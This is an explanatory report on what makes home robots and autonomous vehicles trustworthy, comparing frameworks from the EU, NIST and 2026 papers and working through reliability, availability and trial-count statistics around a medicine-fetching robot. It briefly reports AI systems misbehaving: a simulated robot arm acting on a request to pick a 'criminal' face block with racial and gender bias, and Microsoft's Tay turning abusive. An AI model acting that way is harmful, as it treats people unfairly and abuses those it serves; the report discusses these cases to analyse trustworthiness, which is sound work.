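# Trustworthy robots and autonomous vehicles: reliability, privacy and accountability

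## Machines that sense, decide and act, and what it means to trust them

An embodied autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses software to choose actions and carries them out physically without step-by-step human command. Self-driving taxis are the most familiar kind. Others are delivery drones, warehouse robots and the humanoid robots that a few companies have begun to sell for use at home. Such a machine is trustworthy when it and the people who run it have properties that give others good reason to rely on it. Lists of these properties differ, but three appear repeatedly: reliability (whether the machine does its job without failing), privacy (what happens to the information it gathers about people) and accountability (who has to explain what it did and answer for it).

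Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that 1X is taking pre-orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. Suppose a woman with Parkinson's disease has a robot like this in her flat. She is in the living room with a visiting neighbour and calls out, "Bring me my evening tablets." They are in a brown bottle in the bathroom cabinet, beside an almost identical bottle of her husband's heart medicine.

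### From the request to the tablets

The robot's microphones record the request, its cameras record the rooms it passes through, and sensors in its joints measure where its limbs are. Sensing can fail for ordinary reasons, such as the neighbour talking, the bathroom light being off, or another bottle standing in front of the right one. In a trial in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), a mayonnaise bottle partly hid the mustard bottle that the robot had to pick up, and the software merged the two. The data from this step are the most obviously personal of the errand, since they include the neighbour's voice and the inside of a bathroom. The hardware often comes from several firms. The test robot in *FoRe* (2026), for instance, has an arm from DOBOT, a gripper from Robotiq and cameras from Intel.

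The software then has to work out which object "my evening tablets" refers to. A robot in *FIT-MAC* (2026) was told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. An object detector found the candidate bowls, but a vision-language model (a neural network that handles images and text together) wrongly chose the one next to the ramekin, which the arm then grasped. Better grasping would not have corrected this error. Personal belongings are harder still, because the robot must tell one owner's object from others of the same type. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), the matching software sometimes rated a look-alike as a better match than the user's own object, and the robot went for the look-alike. The same mistake with two similar medicine bottles could put someone in hospital.

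If the software that interprets a request runs on a remote server, its provider also receives the request. In *Position*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a curious cloud provider among those who might learn too much from a home robot. They propose that in private settings the robot should replace the name of a medicine with a general label before passing the request on.

The robot then plans the errand. One program breaks it into steps (go to the bathroom, open the cabinet, grip the bottle, come back) and another works out a collision-free path for the arm. In *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026), language models directed a Tiago robot from the firm PAL Robotics and identified the right object in every trial, but the robot had trouble carrying out the plans. A person had to correct one grasp by hand because the camera was badly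 calibrated, and in another trial the arm bumped into a neighbouring object. Planning also leaves logs, which can reveal more than pictures. Fan and colleagues point out that a robot can anonymise every face it sees and still reveal a diagnosis, because a record of frequent, precise movements to fetch anti-tremor medication suggests Parkinson's disease. Whoever stores the logs, most likely the robot's maker, can make the same inference.

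The robot then has to grasp the bottle. In *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* (2025), 43.6% of the failures on a real robot arose in movement control even though the plan was correct. For example, the gripper missed the pose it needed or a pouring motion went wrong. Perception errors made up 26.9%. Failed grasps also outnumbered mistaken objects in the trials with the mustard bottle. The hand and the network that moves it may come from different companies, so a dropped bottle does not show which company is at fault.

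Last, the robot has to check whether it has the bottle. A camera image can mislead it. In a simulated household in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a book close to the gripper could look as if the gripper already held it, and a program that trusted the image would carry on with an empty gripper. Touch helps with this check. *FoRe* adds force feedback and retries to existing control models. On simulated tasks with a suction gripper and one training demonstration per task, this raised the success rate of π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, from 39.2% to 63.3%. If the robot still cannot finish, a person may step in. Salvador writes that NEO's owners can schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar tasks. A stranger may then be able to see inside the owner's bathroom cabinet.

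Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, sort the parts of such a machine into four layers: the sensors and motors; the operating system and the software that passes messages between components; the algorithms that perceive, plan and control; and the supporting cloud services. Their main observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. The calibration error on the Tiago robot began in the bottom layer and caused a bad grasp, even though every decision in between was correct.

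### Programmed and learned control

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robots into three generations. The robots of the 1950s to 1970s replayed fixed motions without sensor feedback. From the 1970s to the 2000s, robots reacted to input from cameras and force sensors, but only within if-then rules that engineers had written. Since the 2010s, robots have increasingly learned their behaviour from data.

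With programmed control, an engineer would write rules for the medicine errand that specify where the cabinet is, what shape the bottle has and how hard to squeeze. Anyone can read and check such rules, but they fail as soon as the pharmacy changes the packaging. Learned control replaces the rules with a neural network trained on examples. Its most prominent current form is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the network's computation as π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, which includes the camera images, the verbal instruction and the state of its joints. Aₜ is a "chunk", a short sequence of the next movements, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk given that observation.

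Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, mostly robots that people steer by remote control. The model learns to grip a bottle from this training, without anyone writing a rule for it. The robot recordings used to train Physical Intelligence's π0, a 2024 model, came to about 10,000 hours.

The chunks are needed because many large models compute only a few times per second, while smooth motion needs tens of commands per second. The robot carries out one chunk while the network works on the next, so it is always acting on a slightly old picture of the room. Another remedy is to split the work between two models. *Helix*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, describes a slow model that interprets the scene and the goal and a fast one that issues movement commands 200 times per second. Figure's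 *Introducing Helix 02* presents a successor in which the fast model takes in data from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and the position of the whole body, and controls every joint from the legs to the fingers.

Learned control makes a robot more flexible but its behaviour harder to predict. There is no line of code to inspect, so the evidence has to come from tests, which can overstate how well the robot works. Kadam and Parsa review two efforts to disturb a standard simulated benchmark on which leading models score above 90%. In one, testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, and two models from 2024, OpenVLA and π0, fell to 0%. The newer π0.5 held up better but still scored only 38% on one set of tasks. In the other, a new camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. This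 last finding is the worrying one for a robot that fetches tablets. If it had only learned to go to the cabinet and take the brown bottle, it would seem to follow instructions until the cabinet held two brown bottles.

Many machines mix the two kinds of control. Feng and colleagues argue that they should, with a learned network proposing actions and separate checks and hardware safeguards blocking any that would exceed a physical limit. A cap on grip force works no matter what the network has learned, but it doesn't stop the robot from choosing the wrong bottle.

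### Operating domain, updates and the fleet

Any claim about how well a machine works holds only within its operating domain, which is the range of places, conditions and tasks it is meant to handle. For a robotaxi, that might be certain streets of one city in certain weather. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, notes that established safety engineering, including the standards for aircraft and car software, assumes predictable systems in well-defined settings, and usually a human operator to fall back on.

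A factory can be adapted to suit a robot. When BMW tried out a humanoid from Figure at its plant in South Carolina, the robot spent ten months fetching and positioning sheet-metal parts for welding, and BMW put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Householders will not change their homes much for a robot, and Physical Intelligence noted in its announcement of *π0.5* (2025) that every home is different, with different objects in different places. In September 2026, Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had received no training. They completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a version without the company's dataset of human behaviour. They still failed to complete 44%, so "an ordinary home" is too broad a description of their operating domain.

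The machine itself also changes. Makers send over-the-air updates, which deliver new software through the network to machines already in use. An update can reach every home overnight and fix the robot's tendency to confuse brown bottles, but it can also introduce a new fault just as widely. Strictly speaking, test results from before the update apply to a different controller.

A fleet is the set of machines that run on one operator's shared software, and recordings from each can train the model they all use. Developers now especially want recordings of failures. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which trains a model on human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts who intervened. On the hardest of its test tasks, RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Video of a robot fumbling a bottle in the bathroom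 is therefore valuable to its maker. In an FAQ in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X confirms that it uses data from real-world tasks to improve NEO, and says that it does not sell the data and that owners can opt out. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to collect training data faster.

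### What changes when software acts physically

When Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned abusive in 2016, the company took it offline. Rueß uses the case to show how much harder the same mistake would be to undo in a robot. If a chatbot names the wrong medicine, the user can still check the label, but once someone has swallowed the wrong tablets from an open bottle that a robot handed over, correcting the software cannot undo that. The motion of a heavy machine can also amplify an error before anything corrects it. Yang and colleagues cite a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. They also cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure alleges that its robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

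Those forces and cameras also affect people who never bought a robot. The owner of the medicine robot chose it and presumably accepted its terms of use, but her neighbour has agreed to nothing. The neighbour is a bystander, someone the machine senses or affects but who neither owns nor uses it, and her interests may differ from the owner's. Rueß points out that a robot companion that faithfully follows its user's intentions may act against those of everybody else.

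Designers also can't always rely on switching the machine off, because a humanoid has to keep working to stay upright. Choosing another manoeuvre can be worse. Yang and colleagues describe an accident in San Francisco in which a robotaxi misclassified the situation, began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged a pedestrian along the street.

### Trust and trustworthiness

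Trust is a person's attitude toward something she relies on, and trustworthiness is a property of that thing. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, stress the distinction because a person's trust can easily fail to match a system's trustworthiness. After fifty correct deliveries, the owner may stop reading labels and trust the robot beyond its abilities. Researchers call this overtrust, and it leads to misuse. Her husband may refuse to let the robot near the cabinet even if it handles bottles better than he does. This is distrust, which leads to disuse. Trust is "calibrated" when it matches how trustworthy the system is.

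Making a machine more trustworthy does not necessarily make people trust it, or trust it to the right degree. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust alongside principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 covered transparency or explanation, and many assumed that explanations build trust. The experiments that had been done gave mixed results.

Some writers object to using the word "trust" for machines. On a common account, to trust a person is to count on her ability, goodwill and integrity, and to accept that she might betray you. A robot can break, but it has no goodwill towards its owner and cannot betray her. On this view, people can rely on machines but should keep the word "trust" for each other and for their institutions. In practice, talk of trusting a robot also invites people to see it as a moral agent, and Duenser and Douglas warn that this gives developers a way to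 deny responsibility for what they built.

The usual reply is that people rely on the device and also trust its supplier, so "trustworthy" can describe the machine, its maker and its operator together. This seems right for the medicine robot, partly because privacy and accountability make little sense without the maker and operator. A gripper can be reliable, but whether the bathroom footage gets deleted depends on whether a company keeps its promise, and only people and institutions can be held to account for the wrong tablets. The objection is sound for the machine alone, but it doesn't rule out this wider use of the word.

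The problem with the wider usage is that one word now covers parties who may deserve very different degrees of trust. People already use products from companies they distrust, sometimes because an employer requires it. The owner may be right to rely on the robot's grip but wrong to believe what its maker has told her about the recordings, and a single verdict of "trustworthy" would hide that difference from her.

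## Which properties are grouped under trustworthiness

The owner of the medicine robot could better understand the word "trustworthy" if she knew which properties it covered. Published lists of these properties differ. Reliability, privacy and accountability appear regularly, but only some lists have headings for all three, and two of the newest frameworks for robots have no heading for privacy.

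### Lists for AI and for machinery

The European Union's list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group settled on seven requirements after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. AI systems should leave people in control, be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, benefit society and the environment, and have arrangements for accountability. Reliability is listed under technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy, reproducibility and a fallback plan. In the breakdown that Rueß reproduces, accountability covers audits, reports of negative effects, redress, and trade-offs between the requirements.

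The US standards institute NIST gives reliability more prominence. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, also lists seven entries: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST's diagram puts "valid and reliable" at the base, under the other characteristics, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box alongside the others because it relates to all of them. The list has no counterpart to the European headings for human oversight and the environment. NIST is now revising the framework.

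An older NIST document, the *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), is for engineers who build systems in which software senses and controls physical equipment, for example in factories, transport, energy and healthcare. According to Griffor, it sorts their concerns into nine clusters, one of which is trustworthiness. NIST's *Exploring the Dimensions of Trustworthiness* lists safety, security, privacy, resilience and reliability in that cluster. The cluster does not include accountability, fairness or explanation.

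### Three frameworks from 2026

Xspark AI, a robotics company, and university groups in mainland China and Hong Kong published *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* in July 2026. The paper defines trustworthiness as "sustained safe success", meaning that a machine reliably completes its intended tasks while risk stays within acceptable bounds. The definition requires both success and safety because a high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures, and a robot that refuses every request is safe but useless. The paper treats reliability and governability as supporting properties. Governability is whether authorised people can observe, interrupt or take over what the machine does.

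The framework grades claims of trustworthiness from T0 to T5. At T0 nobody has substantiated any claim, and an impressive demonstration may belong here if its makers don't report failures, resets or human help. T1 covers narrow, predefined behaviour within hard physical limits and under constant supervision, such as a fixed sequence in a fenced factory cell. At T2 the machine performs selected skills on its own, but a person must be ready to step in. T3 covers a complete task under validated conditions, such as a warehouse robot picking and placing specified kinds of object. At T4 the machine handles several tasks and copes with foreseeable failures without immediate human help. T5 adds a process for keeping the claim justified as software, tasks and sites change, which includes removing the machine's permissions when the evidence no longer supports them. The medicine robot would presumably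 need at least T3 to fetch tablets on its own, since it has to notice for itself that it has picked up the wrong bottle.

A level applies to a specific combination of machine, tasks, setting and supervision. A simple industrial machine in a well-tested niche can therefore reach T4 while a far more versatile robot stays at T1 or T2. Assessors look at five dimensions: capability, safety, system assurance (such as hardware protection and fallback), evidence, and deployment governance (such as monitoring, incident response and control of updates). Privacy and accountability are not among them, though both appear in a diagram of what can go wrong when machines are untrustworthy. Privacy also appears as a limit on what logs may keep.

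Yang and colleagues instead start from the governance of ordinary software and sort its elements by how they change when the software controls a robot. A few, such as software audits, carry over unchanged. Most, including privacy, consent, responsibility and reliability, need reformulating. Accountability, for instance, now has to cover liability for injured people and damaged property as well as for harm done through information. Other elements, such as physical safety and hardware audits, are new. An audit of the medicine robot's code would not reveal a worn joint sensor, so the new category seems justified.

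The sorting is less convincing for data. Yang and colleagues treat data minimisation for a self-driving car's logs as largely the same as in digital AI. That may be right for some logs, but a home robot's movement records can reveal a diagnosis, as Fan and colleagues pointed out, and ordinary software doesn't usually produce such records.

Yang and colleagues build these elements into a framework for a machine's whole life, from research to scrapping. It has nineteen components in five categories: robust and safe operation; human-centred values; integrity, privacy and equity; accountability and oversight; and sustainability. Reliability is in the first category, but it also affects sustainability, because a machine's lifetime costs are spread over the tasks it completes. In one worked example, a robot attempts 25,000 tasks a year for seven years. When its success rate falls from 96% to 78%,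 the cost of each successful task rises from 1.24 to 1.98 units, an increase of about 60%. The drop in successes alone would raise it by 23%. Most of the rest comes from the cost of dealing with each failure, including human help.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) covers only interactions in which people and robots share a space, and it requires three properties. Safety means keeping physical risk within bounds that depend on the task and the person. "Behavioural intelligibility" means that people can anticipate a robot's movements and tell what it is trying to do. An assistive arm carrying a cup lacks this property if people can't tell whether it will hand the cup over or set it down, even if it never spills. "Perceptual alignment" means that people's beliefs about the robot match what it can do.

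Makers can easily disrupt that match. Pagliarani and colleagues point to home robots with expressive faces and plush surfaces, which gain people's trust before anyone has seen them work. They also cite an experiment in which participants rated a visibly faulty home robot less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with its irreversible or privacy-sensitive requests. They call accountability essential but treat it as a complement to their framework, not part of it.

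| List | Reliability | Privacy | Accountability | Other main entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2019 | Under technical robustness and safety | Own heading, with data governance | Own heading | Human oversight, transparency, fairness, well-being |
| NIST, AI framework, 2023 | Own heading, with validity; base for the rest | Own heading | Own heading, with transparency | Safety, security, explainability, fairness |
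| NIST, cyber-physical systems, 2017 | Named | Named | Absent | Safety, security, resilience |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | Supporting property | Not a dimension | Not a dimension; governance covers part of it | Capability, safety, system assurance, evidence |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Under robust and safe operation | In a shared heading, with integrity and equity | In a shared heading, with oversight | Human-centred values, sustainability |
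| Pagliarani and colleagues, 2026 | Not a dimension; users should judge it correctly | Not a dimension | A complement outside the framework | Safety, intelligibility, perceptual alignment |

### Ethics lists and engineering lists

Accountability appears in the headings of the two general AI lists and of Yang and colleagues' governance framework, but not in NIST's list for cyber-physical systems or in the other two frameworks for robots. This fits the expectation that ethicists would list accountability and privacy, while engineers would list reliability and safety. Safety and privacy do not divide the two groups this way, since safety appears in every row and NIST's engineers included privacy in 2017.

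For *Never trust, always verify*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) gathered a much larger sample, 100 reports by governments, companies, universities and international bodies on six continents, and counted keywords in the reports' principles. Eleven properties recurred across most continents: transparency, privacy, fairness, security, safety, responsibility, accountability, explainability, well-being, human rights and inclusiveness. Tidjon and Khomh added sustainability as a twelfth. They also searched for reliability, but it was not among the twelve.

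That absence is probably due in part to counting words in headings. Tidjon and Khomh's entry for the European expert group's checklist records only the seven headings, so it would miss the reliability covered under "technical robustness and safety". Microsoft, Australia and India each pair reliability with safety in a heading. People who write ethics principles more often put the question of whether machines work under safety or robustness, so its absence from headings doesn't show that they don't care about it. But this grouping can hide unreliability. A robot that stops harmlessly in the hallway every time is safe, so a reader who checks only for safety would not notice that it never delivers the tablets.

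Tidjon and Khomh also report a list by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, who gives the properties of trustworthy computing as reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI, Wing adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical conduct. Privacy was already part of trustworthy computing, and accountability was added for AI. One reason for adding it may be that older safety engineering usually relied on a human operator. Rueß asks for dependability in systems under human control, and for trustworthiness in systems that increasingly lack that control.

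Industry's priorities look much like the older computing list. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) presents five gaps in standards that emerged from a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. One concerns data governance and privacy, and another safety and reliability. Accountability is not a separate gap, but the discussion of the data gap warns that legal accountability may be unclear after an incident because several organisations share the data.

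### Why the properties belong together

Treating reliability, privacy and accountability as parts of one property needs an argument, since properties can be listed together merely because each is desirable. One possible argument follows.

1. The people exposed to a machine usually cannot inspect it.
2. To decide whether to rely on it, they need to learn from others whether it works, what it learns about them and who answers if it harms them.
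3. A bad answer to any one of these questions defeats good reason to rely on it.
4. So nobody should call the machine trustworthy without having examined all three.

The premise about inspection is fairly safe. A patient cannot interpret a neural network, and a visiting neighbour has no access to the logs or the maker's contracts. NIST notes that even assessors have difficulty telling whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or respectful of privacy. The questions in the second premise cover three ways an exposed person can be harmed: the machine can injure her or fail when she relies on it, it can reveal information about her, and she can be left to bear the damage alone.

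Two imaginary care robots test the third premise. One lifts patients in and out of bed for years without a failure, but films their bedrooms and sends the recordings to its maker. The other processes its camera images on board and deletes them at once, but drops one patient in fifty. Hardly anyone would call either robot trustworthy, and improving what each already does well would not help, since better encryption, for example, would not stop the second robot from dropping patients.

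The robot that drops patients would fail on every list in the table. The one that films bedrooms would fail on the European list and both of NIST's, but nothing in the five dimensions of *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would obviously keep it from reaching T4. Under Pagliarani and colleagues' framework, it would score lower only if people misjudged what it could sense, so a robot that filmed openly might pass.

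One can object that the third premise is too strong, because people rely on a machine for something in particular. A nurse who knows about the filming still has excellent reason to expect the robot to lift the patient safely. The objection is correct and limits what the argument proves. A bad answer on privacy undermines the case for having the robot in the bedroom, but not confidence in the lift. If the robot needs the camera to find the patient, she cannot accept the lift and decline the camera. The premise therefore holds where people cannot accept one of the machine's properties without the others. It would be weaker for a robot that could still lift the patient after she covered its camera.

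Accountability is the hardest of the three properties to fit under trustworthiness. A robot might never fail and record nothing, yet have a maker that has gone out of business and an operator who cannot be traced. There would be nothing to answer for, but the patient cannot know that the robot will never fail. She has only its record so far, and perhaps an old promise about recordings that no one now has to keep. Someone who will have to pay for a fault has a reason to look for it early, so accountability gives her indirect grounds for believing that the robot is reliable and protects her privacy. This fits NIST's choice to draw accountability alongside all the other characteristics.

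The properties also affect one another. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that incomplete or badly governed data can create a safety problem by changing how a robot interprets its surroundings and responds to people. A company may miss such problems if separate departments review privacy and safety.

Reliability, privacy and accountability are not enough to make a robot trustworthy. Yang and colleagues describe a simulated test in which a robot arm had to choose between blocks that carried photographs of faces. When told to pick the "criminal" block, it acted on the request, and its choices showed racial and gender bias. A robot could do this reliably, keep the photographs confidential and have an owner who accepts full responsibility, and still be unfit for use around people. Fairness and security probably belong on any full list of properties too.

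### An average or a minimum for each

Suppose an assessor scores each property from 0 to 1. The robot that films bedrooms gets 0.99 for reliability, 0.05 for privacy and 0.80 for accountability, and a mediocre robot gets 0.60 for each. The filming robot ranks higher if the assessor compares average scores (0.61 against 0.60) but lower if the assessor compares lowest scores (0.05 against 0.60). Even if privacy gets more weight in the average, good enough lifting can still make up for some filming. If the third premise of the argument is right, the assessor should not average the scores.

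NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". In the graded framework of *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a machine's level cannot exceed that of its least adequately supported safety-critical dimension, but a weak score on other dimensions does not limit it. Pagliarani and colleagues use a minimum within a single property. They define a robot's safety margin during contact as ρ = 1 − F/Fₘₐₓ, where F is the force on the person and Fₘₐₓ is the highest force permissible for that person and situation, and report the lowest value of ρ over the whole movement. If a robot presses gently for a minute and then hits someone at twice the limit, its result is −1.

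Taking the lowest of several scores also has a weakness, because it requires a common scale and nobody can say what makes 0.60 for privacy equal to 0.60 for reliability. It is better to set a separate minimum for each property. No one then has to decide how much lost privacy is equivalent to a dropped patient, and buyers can still compare the machines that meet every minimum.

For physical quantities, engineers can sometimes calculate the threshold for an alarm. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot whose error about its own position must stay below 0.50 metres. If the error grows by up to 0.02 metres a day, perhaps because dust collects on a sensor, and maintenance can take seven days, the alarm has to go off at 0.50 − 7 × 0.02 = 0.36 metres at the latest. If the error grew by 0.08 metres a day, the result would be negative and no threshold would work, so the operator would need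 faster maintenance or a narrower operating domain.

There is no comparable calculation for how much bedroom footage is too much. NIST leaves such thresholds to human judgement, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves its quantitative limits to standards for each field of use. Whoever sets these limits will face pressure to relax them. Yang and colleagues would let only the authority that accepts the remaining risk relax safety limits, and would require a record of the decision. Otherwise, a series of small concessions can make a system less safe while every indicator still looks normal. The same rule would make sense for privacy limits.

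Fixed minimums can also keep out machines that some people want. A woman who is paralysed may gladly accept a bedroom camera if the alternative is waiting for a carer who comes twice a day. It seems reasonable to let her waive a minimum that protects only her, though she can't waive a neighbour's protection.

### What a single label hides

A more general objection is that the properties often conflict, while the label "trustworthy" gives the impression that they always go together. Someone who sees only the label cannot tell how the maker resolved these conflicts. NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and Rueß mentions that privacy and transparency requirements seem to contradict each other. Conflicts can arise even within one property. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, a robot that exaggerates a movement makes its goal easier to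 recognise, but the movement may become harder to predict. A softer body can cushion a collision but also make the robot's motion harder to control.

A general seal of approval would also encourage people to trust a robot too broadly. Pagliarani and colleagues describe users who trust a robot in everything it does because it has earned their trust in one task. They assume, for instance, that a robot that grasps objects reliably will also hand them over safely. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend instead publishing a profile that gives separate results for each dimension and states which users, tasks and conditions they apply to.

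The objection is a good argument against a single grade, but not for assessing the properties separately. NIST observes that people typically study these properties of cyber-physical systems separately. This hides conflicts even more than a label does. For example, one reviewer can ask for less footage and another for more, and neither has to deal with the other's request. The European expert group at least acknowledges such conflicts by listing trade-offs under accountability. NIST adds that an analysis can reveal a trade-off without settling it, and that whoever settles it should do so openly and be able to justify the choice.

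## Reliability, and how it differs from safety, robustness and security

Reliability is the probability that a system does its specified job without failure, for a stated time or number of tasks, under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little unless one knows the period or number of tasks it covers. For example, a care robot that drops the patient in one lift out of fifty has a reliability of 98% per lift, but if it lifts the same patient four times a day, the chance that it drops her at least once within a week is 43%.

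### What counts as a failure

In 1980, a committee of computer engineers began to settle the subject's vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which grew from this work, defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A worn joint sensor in the medicine robot is a fault. It may cause an error, a wrong value inside the system, such as a wrong estimate of where the robot's hand is. A failure happens only when the error affects what the robot does for its user, for example when the hand knocks the bottle into the sink instead of grasping it. Many errors never cause a failure, because a fresh reading overwrites the wrong value or because the robot doesn't need it.

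Some failures matter much more to the owner than others. If the robot brings the right tablets three hours late, it has failed on timing. If it reports that it can't find the bottle, she knows about the failure and can send her neighbour. Avižienis and colleagues call this a signalled failure. In an unsignalled failure, the robot hands over the heart medicine as if nothing were wrong. This is far more dangerous, but a plain success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

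A robot can meet its written specification and still fail its user because the specification left something out. Avižienis and colleagues accept that whether a system has failed can therefore be a matter of judgement. Two testers can watch the same trials and report different reliabilities if, for instance, only one of them counts a delivery that needed three attempts as a success.

### Failure over time

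The simplest model of reliability assumes that a working machine is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has already run. Call this failure rate λ. In a short interval Δt the machine fails with probability λΔt, so it survives with probability 1 − λΔt. To survive for a time t it has to get through t/Δt such intervals one after the other, which has the probability (1 − λΔt)^(t/Δt). As the intervals become shorter, this approaches

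R(t) = exp(−λt).

A robot with a mean time to failure of 500 hours has a failure rate λ of 0.002 per hour. The probability that it runs without a failure is exp(−0.016), or 98.4%, for an eight-hour day, 81.9% for 100 hours, and 36.8% for 500 hours. Almost two in three such robots therefore fail before the 500-hour mean, and half fail within 347 hours.

This model assumes that an old machine is as reliable as a new one, which is true of some things but not others. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of its statistics handbook, recommends the model for the long flat stretch of the "bathtub curve". On this curve, the failure rate starts high as manufacturing defects come to light, stays roughly level for most of a product's life and rises again as parts wear out.

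The formula can be badly wrong near the ends of the curve. Suppose that the tendons in a robot's fingers snap at some point between 900 and 1,100 hours of use, with every moment equally likely. The mean is 1,000 hours, so the formula gives a tendon that has lasted 950 hours a 90% chance of lasting another 100, when the real chance is one in three. If a failure rate changes slowly, NIST suggests splitting the product's life into weeks or months and using a separate constant rate for each.

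Software doesn't wear out the way a tendon does, but it can also break the assumption of a constant failure rate. A faulty update sends the machine back to the steep early part of the failure-rate curve. Many software faults also depend on the situation and hardly at all on how long the robot has been running. For example, a robot that confuses two brown bottles will do so whenever it finds them together, but not in a home with only one. For such faults, it makes more sense to count failures per task than per hour, and to specify the tasks.

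### Availability

Reliability is easy to confuse with availability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as "readiness for correct service". In numbers, availability is the share of time in which the machine works:

A = U / (U + D),

where U is the average running time between failures and D is the average time it takes to get the machine working again.

A robot that crashes once in 100 hours but restarts in six minutes has an availability of 100 / 100.1, or 99.9%. Another robot fails only once in 2,000 hours, but its owner then waits 200 hours for a spare part, so its availability is 2,000 / 2,200, or 90.9%. The second robot is still more reliable over an eight-hour day, because it has a 99.6% chance of getting through the day without a failure, compared with 92.3% for the first.

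Which of the two is better depends on what a failure interrupts. The quick restart is clearly better for vacuuming, where a six-minute pause hardly matters. It is the wrong choice for lifting a patient, who could be left suspended in the robot's arms for those six minutes. An advertised "99.9% uptime" doesn't show how often the machine stops halfway through a job.

### Tasks with many steps

Fetching the tablets takes perhaps ten steps, from understanding the request to handing over the bottle. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the robot will complete all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To complete the whole errand 95% of the time, it would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time on each step. Impressive demonstrations of single skills are therefore weak evidence that a robot can complete long chores reliably. Even a low error rate produces many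 errors when a robot acts often. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

The figure of 60% also assumes that the robot never recovers from a failed step. If it can detect each failure and retry the step once, with the same 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The whole errand then succeeds with probability 0.9975¹⁰, or 97.5%, even though no single skill has improved. But second attempts often fail for the same reason as the first. If half of the failed steps would fail again on the retry, the errand succeeds only 78% of the time. Some failures, such as a smashed bottle, allow no retry.

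The success rate of a long task also depends on whether its steps fail independently. If a robot does every step correctly in 95% of homes and every step wrong in the rest, perhaps because of the lighting there, each step has an average success rate of 95%, and so does the whole errand. For the same average success rate per step, more errands succeed when failures are concentrated in a few runs than when they are scattered across many, but in this example the robot fails every time for the same 5% of owners.

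### How many trials are enough

Suppose a maker wants to show that its robot fails no more than once in 1,000 deliveries. If the robot never fails in trials, how many trials does the maker need?

If the true probability of failure is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run becomes less and less likely as p grows, so one can ask which values of p would make the observed run a rare stroke of luck. By convention "rare" means less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p. So n ≈ 3/p, or, the other way round,

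p ≤ 3/n with 95% confidence.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once in 1,000 deliveries (p = 0.001), the maker needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the maker needs about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim. The 95% means that a robot that fails more often than once in 1,000 deliveries would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't follow that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

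The owner who stopped reading labels after fifty correct deliveries had far less evidence than she thought. At the same level of confidence, fifty successes in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as one delivery in seventeen.

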